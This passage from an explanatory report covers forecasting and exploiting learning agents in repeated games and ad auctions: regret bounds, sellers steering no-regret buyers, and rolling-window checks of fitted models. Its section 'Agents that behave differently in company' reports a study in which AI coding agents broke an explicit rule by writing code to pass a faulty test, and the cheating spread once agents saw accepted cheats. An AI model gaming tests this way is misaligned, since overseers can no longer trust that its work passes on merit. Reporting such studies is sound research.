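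The advantage after the shift also came partly from better information. Even when predicting a whole series, gradient descent used the latest figures on clicks and costs, whereas the machine-learning methods saw only bids. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network the click and cost figures too, its error over a shifted series, previously the highest of all the methods, fell to only slightly above that of gradient descent. Under stable conditions, the same information did not improve the machine-learning forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse.

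The choice of days may also have affected the results. Because bids rose on all of these days, the test favours any model whose forecasts tend to be too high. This might explain why the best-response forecast had a lower error after the shift than under stable conditions.

The forecasts improved further when Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that advertisers might care about how visible their adverts were as well as about profit. The error of gradient descent over a stable series fell from 12.0% to 10.8%, and the change helped for 68% of advertisers. This suggests that profit alone was the wrong payoff for many of them, although nobody could check the estimated values against the true ones.

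This comparison dates from 2020 and used ordinary machine-learning methods of the time. A modern forecasting model might do better under stable conditions, but it would still have difficulty predicting a response to new prices or competition if its only data were past bids.

### When payoffs add to the history

In Wang and colleagues' games, the payoffs never changed and the two players' moves always determined the result, so a flexible statistical model could learn how an agent responded to wins and losses without the payoffs as input. Payoffs are more useful for prediction when they vary from round to round and the forecaster can observe the changes.

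*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) studies this situation theoretically. An agent, such as an advertiser, repeatedly chooses one of k actions. Each action has a cost that changes over time, which everyone sees before the agent chooses, and a fixed average value between 0 and 1, which the forecaster doesn't know. Alaei and colleagues note that if the costs never changed, the forecaster could predict the action the agent had chosen most often.

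The forecaster assumes that the agent's total regret after T rounds is at most a known amount f(T). Regret is the loss compared with the best action in each round at that round's costs. As with the rationalizable set, the forecaster keeps every combination of values that fits the agent's choices. It then predicts the action that would be best for the largest share of these combinations.

Suppose an advertiser with no regret chooses between two positions, A and B. It bought A when A cost 0.3 more than B, and bought B when A cost 0.7 more, so A must be worth between 0.3 and 0.7 more than B. If A now costs 0.4 more, it is the better purchase for 67.5% of the remaining combinations of values, so the forecaster predicts A. If the advertiser buys B instead, A must be worth between 0.3 and 0.4 more than B, which leaves about a third of those combinations. Each wrong prediction thus narrows the range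 of possible values.

Alaei and colleagues prove that if an agent's total regret is at most f(T), following these predictions would give a total regret of at most order k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T. The average regret of the predictions therefore goes to zero if f(T) grows slowly enough. The bound holds however the agent chooses its actions, so the forecaster doesn't need to know its learning rule.

The guarantee covers the quality of the predicted actions, not whether they match the agent's. If two actions always have the same value and cost, no method can tell which one the agent will pick, but either prediction has zero regret. Alaei and colleagues bound the number of wrong predictions only when one action is strictly best in every round, and the bound depends on how much better that action is than the next best. Their method also predicts a single action, not the probabilities needed for a log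 score.

The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. Even with two actions and an agent that never makes a mistake, the bound on total regret, using the constants in the proof, is about 20,000 after 10,000 rounds. That is 2 per round, even though no action is worth more than 1. After a million rounds, the bound is about 0.03 per round. The method may do much better in practice, but the paper contains no experiments.

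Payoffs are therefore most useful when conditions have moved outside the range in the log and the forecaster can observe the change. They can also help when the log is short, as with Waugh and colleagues' simulated drivers. When conditions are stable and the log is long, a good model of recent moves is usually enough.

A competing advertiser usually lacks the click and cost figures that Microsoft had for each possible bid, so it would probably do better to start by predicting from a rival's recent bids and add a payoff model only if that improves predictions of new bids.

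## Does the forecast hold once someone acts on it or the deployment changes?

A forecast fitted to past play can fail as soon as someone uses it. For example, if an advertiser predicts a rival agent's bids and changes its own bids in response, the rival faces a different auction from the one that produced the data. The forecast can also fail when the rival's owner installs a new model or when the rival encounters different agents, even if every payoff stays the same.

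### Acting on a forecast in Game 1

Suppose Column's owner studies the session from Game 1 and forecasts that Row will play Up 11% of the time. Left is better for Column only if that rate is below 9.1%, so Column plays Right in round 1.

Suppose Row notices the switch before round 2. Row earns nothing from Up and 10 from Down against a Column that always plays Right. Row's own choices in that session implied λ = 0.83. With that value, the logit rule predicts that Row will now play Up about once in 4,000 rounds. The table gives Column's average payoff from each option, assuming the two players choose independently.

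| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always Right | 9.10 | 8.00 |
| Always Left | 8.89 | 9.00 |
| Old habit (Left 68% of the time) | 8.96 | 8.68 |

Compared with its old habit, Column gains 0.14 in round 1 and loses 0.68 in round 2.

This does not show up in the log score. A forecast that Row plays Up 11% of the time scores −0.347 on average if it is correct, and −0.117 if Row always plays Down. Column's best move depends only on whether Row plays Up more or less than 9.1% of the time, so when Row switches to always playing Down, acting on the forecast costs Column money even though the score improves. A forecaster who acts on a forecast therefore has to track earnings as well as scores.

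Column can anticipate the problem with a model of how Row responds, but not with a count of Row's past moves. With the same λ, Row's rate of Up falls to 9.1% once Column cuts Left from 68% to about 66%, and any bigger shift makes Right the worse choice for Column. This calculation assumes that Row follows the logit rule and reacts at once, and neither is certain from the log.

When opponents are matched at random, as in the experiment by Selten and Chmura, one player can make a forecast wrong for many. If one of the four Column players had switched permanently to Right, the group's rate of Left would have fallen to 51%. By the same rule, Row's rate of Up would have fallen to 2.6%, making Right the worse choice for all four Column players.

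The Nash forecast can still hold when both players know it, since neither gains by changing strategy. But this also means Column can't use the forecast to earn more. If Row plays Up exactly 1/11 of the time, Column earns 8.91 from either Left or Right.

### Exploiting a buyer that learns slowly

Row lost little in this example because it reacted quickly. Many standard learning algorithms react slowly, and an opponent who knows this can plan its moves accordingly. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call an algorithm mean-based if it almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best. In a game of T rounds, it plays any action that trails by more than γT with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Exponential weights is mean-based, as are several other popular no-regret algorithms.

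In the main example, a seller offers one item per round to one buyer. Each round, the item has a one-half chance of being worth $0.25 to the buyer, a one-quarter chance of being worth $0.50 and a one-quarter chance of being worth $1. The buyer runs a mean-based algorithm that keeps separate totals for each of the three values. With a fixed price, the seller can make at most $0.25 per round on average, or $300 over 1,200 rounds.

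The seller can earn more by giving the item away for the first 600 rounds to a buyer who bids $1, and then charging $1. When the item is worth $1, the buyer never loses by bidding. When it is worth $0.50, the buyer gains $0.50 per purchase in the first half and loses $0.50 per purchase in the second, so its total stays positive until the end and it keeps buying. When it is worth $0.25, the buyer's losses cancel its early gains by round 800 and it stops buying. The seller therefore sells in all of rounds 601 to 800 and in about half of the remaining 400, earning $400.

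The seller can take almost everything the item is worth to the buyer, which is $600 here, by offering a wider range of bids. The same scheme works whatever the buyer's values are, so a seller who knows the learning rule doesn't need to estimate the payoffs. But a buyer can always bid nothing, so a no-regret buyer can't lose money on average in the long run. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) concludes that even a seller who knows every buyer's exact algorithm can't average more per round than the highest value any buyer places on the item.

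Buyers can limit their losses. If this buyer never bids above its value for the item, a seller who starts with a high minimum price and lowers it later can still make $350. Braverman and colleagues construct a no-regret algorithm that limits the seller to $300. The algorithm compares its results with what it would have earned from fixed bids and from the bids it would have made if the item had been worth less to it.

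### A small game with three actions

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended this analysis from auctions to general games. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the other player best-respond. They prove that an opponent can earn about this much against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. In the game below, adapted from theirs, the opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value. The opponent chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

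| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants the outcome Bottom-Right. But if it announces a strategy that plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 per round. The highest payoff the opponent can get by announcing a strategy is zero.

Suppose instead that it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far.

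| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

Mid is the best response to Bottom in every round of the second half, but the learner avoids it because it did badly in the first half. The opponent earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. Against actual exponential weights, which shifts its probabilities gradually, the same plan would earn about 0.26 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.80 over 100,000, with the learning rate tuned to the length of the game.

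External regret does not detect this, because the learner earns zero in total and no fixed action would have earned more. The opponent has no external regret either, so an observer who fits a coarse correlated equilibrium to the log finds that it fits perfectly. The learner's swap regret is 0.45 per round, because replacing every Right with Mid would have earned one more point in each of 450 rounds.

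The plan would not have worked against a learner with low swap regret. Hartline explains that such a learner in effect keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches to Right, the record for Right starts afresh and soon shows that Mid would do better. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret goes to zero. In the rounds where the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the opponent's average play in those rounds, so the opponent gets no more from those rounds than it could have got by announcing that average in advance.

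Opponents also can't beat the Stackelberg value in constant-sum games, or when the learner has only two actions. Game 1 meets both conditions, so against a no-regret Row, Column can't average more than 8.91 in the long run. Column earned 9.01 in the session only because Row had some regret.

In other games, low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient to protect the learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without it, some game lets an opponent keep earning more than the Stackelberg value. But the protection can take effect slowly. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner loses only 0.01 by making the wrong choice, so a swap regret of 0.005 lets the opponent average 0.5 per round, even though the Stackelberg value is zero. Hartline also notes that games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions than low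 swap regret.

### When rivals know the fitted model

For an agent that runs a mean-based algorithm, being predictable is nearly the same as being exploitable. Deng and colleagues point out that each action's total payoff so far is almost enough to predict the agent's next move. A rival that knows the agent's payoffs and has a log of play can calculate these totals, then choose its own moves to steer them.

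A rival that doesn't know an agent's payoffs has to experiment to find the best strategy to commit to against it. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) proves that the number of rounds this search takes can grow exponentially with the size of the game against some mean-based learners. The search is efficient against learners with low swap regret. A good estimate of the agent's payoffs would presumably let a rival skip the search, so the agent's owner has a reason to keep such estimates private.

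Nobody has shown that language models are mean-based, so these theorems don't directly cover them. But the pricing agents that failed to recover after customers' tastes changed were also slow to abandon what had worked. A rival could probably exploit this slowness in a similar way, by making one response profitable for a while and then changing the conditions.

### Agents that behave differently in company

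An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody is trying to exploit it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, and agents could report the fault instead. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had the same rule against cheating.

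Some of the difference between working alone and in a team came from the instructions. Agents in teams were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and when lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A cleaner experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Share that cheated | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
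| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Forecasts based on logs from before the exposure would have missed these results, because a log with no cheating teammates can't show how an agent responds to one. GPT-4.1 cheated less than GPT-5.6 Terra before either had seen a cheat and much more afterwards, so those forecasts would even have ranked the two in the wrong order. A constant-rate forecast of 9% for GPT-4.1 would score −2.08 after one accepted cheat, far worse than a coin flip.

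An equilibrium model would be no better at predicting the change, because the tests and the rule stayed the same. To match GPT-4.1's behaviour before and after, a logit model would need the product of λ and the payoff advantage of cheating to rise by 4.1. An analyst who fitted the model to both periods could wrongly conclude that someone had changed the agent's incentives.

How long the effect of seeing an accepted cheat lasts depends on what the agent carries forward. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents containing one planted cheater, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but on the next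 problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Smaller changes in what the agents saw also mattered. About a third still cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected. When an unlabelled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 if one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 if there were two warnings. A forecaster would therefore need to know what the agent has read, which a log of its moves doesn't contain.

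These were programming tasks, and Vaid did not test whether sharp bargaining or bidding tactics spread in the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside the laboratory in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced each other.

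### New versions and new participants

Switching an agent to a new model version can change its behaviour as much as changing its opponents can. In the bluffing game of Pechon-Elkins and Chun, Gemini 2.0 Flash bluffed in 29% of the rounds where it had a low value, and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 71%. If an owner had replaced the first with the second, a forecast based on the old rate would have had an average log score of −0.98 per move in those rounds, compared with −0.60 for one based on the new rate. A rival might learn of the replacement, or of reworded instructions, only from the agent's moves.

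Results from one setting may not show which model is more easily influenced in another. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, but in Vaid's own experiments the Claude model was the only one that never cheated. Both the model versions and the tasks differed, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

An equilibrium model may have an advantage when participants join or leave, because the forecaster can add or remove players and solve it again. This requires knowing the newcomer's payoffs, and it assumes that the other agents keep the same λ and goals when the group changes. Vaid's results are a reason to doubt that assumption.

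### A routine for checking the fit

An outsider cannot see most of these changes, so the forecaster has to watch for their effects. Published tests support some steps of the following routine for doing so. The other steps are inferences from the results above, and none of these studies tests the routine as a whole.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Check a sample of logged moves against the agent's actual replies | Published: software errors reversed some of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first results |
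| 2. Refit on a rolling window of recent moves, and score each fit on the moves that follow | Mostly inference |
| 3. Compare the scores with the constant-rate baseline | Published: it matched or beat the equilibrium and QRE forecasts in the bluffing game |
| 4. Compare them with a repeat-last-move baseline | Inference |
| 5. Track the agent's regret, and the forecaster's own earnings, in each window | Inference |
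| 6. Stop using the fit when it loses to either baseline, and start again after any known change | Inference |

In the closest published test of step 2, Nisan and Noti re-estimated bidders' values using only the second half of their auctions. Dropping the early play reduced every method's error in the second-price auctions, from 5.09 to 4.46 coins for quantal regret and from nearly 10 to about 8 for the two equilibrium methods. However, the test measured how well the methods recovered payoffs, not how well they predicted moves.

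The window has to be long enough to separate the forecasts. If Column plays Left 68% of the time, about 50 moves are enough to show, by two standard errors, that the Nash forecast of 0.909 does worse than the constant rate. The QRE forecast of 0.638 is much closer to 68%, so showing the same for it would take about 2,000 moves. These figures assume independent moves, and runs of the same move would usually raise them. A close result in a short window is no reason to prefer the more complicated model.

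The repeat-last-move baseline sets the probability that the agent will repeat its last move to the fraction of times it has done so before. With two actions, this also works for an agent that nearly always switches, because the fraction is close to zero. The baseline would have done well on the long runs in the matching pennies example.

Measuring regret in separate windows can reveal a failure to adapt that regret over the whole record misses. In the three-action game, the learner's external regret over all 1,000 rounds was zero. In four successive windows of 250 rounds it was 0, 0, 1.2 and 1.0 per round, so a forecaster would have seen the problem in the third window. A jump like this shows that the agent hasn't adapted to its current conditions, but not whether an opponent is exploiting it or the market has changed. The calculation requires the agent's payoffs, so a forecaster who has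 only estimates of them should repeat it for each plausible set.

After a known change, such as a new model version or a change in the forecaster's own strategy, the safest start is to count the agent's moves since the change. The old equilibrium fit may still help predict the response to a new price, since the payoff-based model of the Bing auctions had an advantage only when conditions shifted. The forecaster can test this by recording the old fit's prediction before the next price change and scoring it afterwards.
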